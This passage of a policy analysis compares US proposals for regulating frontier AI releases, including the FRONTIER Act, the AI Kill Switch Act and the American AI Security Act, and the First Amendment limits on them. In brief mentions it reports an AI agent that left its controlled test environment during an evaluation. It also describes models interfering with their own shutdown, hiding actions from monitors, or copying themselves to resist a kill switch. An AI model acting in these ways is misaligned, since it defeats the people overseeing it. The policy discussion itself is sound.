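The strictest proposal applies before any release. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. If such a system could escape its developer's control, a rule that began at release would come too late. The July incident makes this argument more concrete, though the models involved were far less capable than the systems the statement covers. The statement gives little guidance on today's models, and if testing keeps getting harder, scientists may never reach the agreement it requires.

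The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose any restriction, developers could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The center thinks no president should have sole control over releases. Anthropic has also supported a statutory power to block a release, with stated reasons and a right of appeal. Such a power suits hosted models well. For published weights, an order helps only if officials know about the release in advance, so the law would also have to require developers to notify them.

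The Federation of American Scientists would keep the review under Executive Order 14409 but improve its evidence. It objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and leaving the final decision to federal agencies. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money. But several work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be less independent of the government than of the industry.

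OpenAI accepted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but does not want such restrictions to become the long-term default. Sam Altman said the company was working towards general availability "as fast as we can". Advocates of open weights object more broadly, because a temporary restriction on a hosted model delays access, while a restriction on weights can prevent their publication altogether.

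OpenAI's position does not settle what should happen when a launch goes badly. A company can oppose routine approval and still accept an emergency power, and the main bills in Congress take roughly that approach.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, developers would not need permission to release a model. Anyone deploying a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risks by the time it launches. Releasing an existing model's weights could count as a "substantial modification" and require another report.

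Larger developers would have more duties. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

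The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. The first order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary judgement. To continue it, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings.

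The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, see the information behind the order and get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof. These protections are much better than those Anthropic had in June, but courts generally could not review an order until it became final. According to Mills, the Commerce Department lifted the June controls completely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The shutdown had lasted 19 days. Under the bill, a shutdown could last more than twice as long before a judge considered the evidence.

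The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That is meant to prevent another improvised order, though an official who said that a risk was serious but not imminent might still try to use export controls.

The bill's default is about right for hosted models, but the bill is weaker on open weights. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. The developer could also publish its risk report at the same time as the weights, leaving officials no time to read it before the release.

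The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. It would cover companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, if the model cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it the previous year. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to suspend users, stop the model from running and shut it down.

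*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, allowing the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or killing ten people or causing $100 million in economic damage by doing something its developer did not intend. A newly discovered flaw in a model's safeguards, like the one reported in June, would probably not be grounds for an order until it had led to such an incident.

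The bill excludes events during "structured testing", but it is hard to say whether that exclusion covers the July break-in. OpenAI's agent was undergoing an evaluation, but it had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition requires. The sponsors may not have had such a case in mind, since the draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident.

Within 48 hours of an order, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider it. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, which is a deemed decision in the government's favour. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, so slow officials would keep both dangerous and harmless models offline.

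Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models can resist shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere or disabling the switch. Published weights pose a simpler version of this problem. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside the bill, unless the government used its power to update the definitions each year. The bill was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

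### The American AI Security Act and other proposals

The American AI Security Act would come closest to licensing. Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September. Mills reports that it would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, so the agency could check whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The existing classified test covers only hacking.

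Mills mentions no power for the NSA to refuse a release. Without that power, the bill would require a review but set no default for its outcome, and a developer could release a model that had done badly in it. If the developer had to wait for the NSA's approval, the review would become case-by-case licensing. The House had not voted on the bill by 20 September.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
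|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Publish a report by launch | Keep the ability to shut the model down | Give the NSA access before launch |
| What lets officials intervene | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | The planned release itself |
| Default for release | Allowed | Allowed | Review first |

A September 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also leans towards case-by-case review. It would require developers to send information to the Energy Department before deploying an advanced AI system (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

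State legislatures have mostly let developers release models without permission. The laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations of this kind. If Congress passed it and the Commerce Department enforced it weakly, the states could do little to compensate.

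The Institute for Law & AI thinks the June episode shows an urgent need for federal legislation. Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills, since they lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the Constitution allows

A law that required approval before release would face a First Amendment challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would probably not treat model weights as protected speech, because weights instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The paper relies partly on a case about encryption software, in which a federal appeals court distinguished code that programmers read from code that only a computer reads. That decision does not bind other courts. The First Amendment is more likely to protect training algorithms and text that people write with a model's help.

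If the First Amendment does apply, compulsory approval would be an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. Courts accept such schemes only if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judicial review is available, and the government has the burden of justifying a refusal. That burden seems to rule out a presumption of denial. Even under case-by-case review, the government would have to approve a release when the evidence was evenly balanced.

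On Mark and Scher's reading, the law would leave the most room for a presumption of denial on releases of model weights, where the practical case for one is also strongest. Weights are the hardest release to undo and probably have the least protection as speech. Hosted models are easier to withdraw, and the text people produce with them is more likely to be protected. But a court could also decide that publishing weights is a way for researchers to communicate, and the law would then no longer leave more room for a presumption of denial on weights than on hosted models.

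The government could avoid these procedural conditions if a court found that its rule had nothing to do with the content of speech. That would be hard to argue if the rule tested whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon. A court might then ask whether the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and Mark and Scher think national security could satisfy that requirement. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations.

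An outright ban on publication is harder to defend because the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with sources on the subject. A ban on publishing model weights would face the same problem once a foreign developer published an equivalent model.

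Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to authorise an approval scheme, because courts are reluctant to find such broad powers in older laws. The present framework, with its classified test and unpublished procedure, would be hard to defend if a court regarded it as compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that not even the administration knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

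Both authors favour restricting dangerous models, so the obstacles they identify deserve more weight than their confidence that a well-drafted law would survive.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the dispute is about facts. If foreign open models fell two years behind the best closed ones, refusing to let American developers publish weights would gain much more time. It would achieve less if existing open models already gave attackers most of the help they needed. Better records of how often users get past the safeguards on hosted models would help settle whether those models need a review before launch.

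Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard for independent verifiers, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage is $10 billion. Someone who thinks a developer must first show that its system is safe would reject it, and someone who thinks the people at risk should have a say might too. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific agreement and also public support, which no test of a model can provide.

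People also differ over whom to trust. The Center for American Progress worries about a president who rewards friendly companies, while supporters of government review worry about companies judging their own products. A published record of orders, reasons and appeals would show whether officials had abused their power, but it would not persuade someone who thinks no government should decide who may publish a model.
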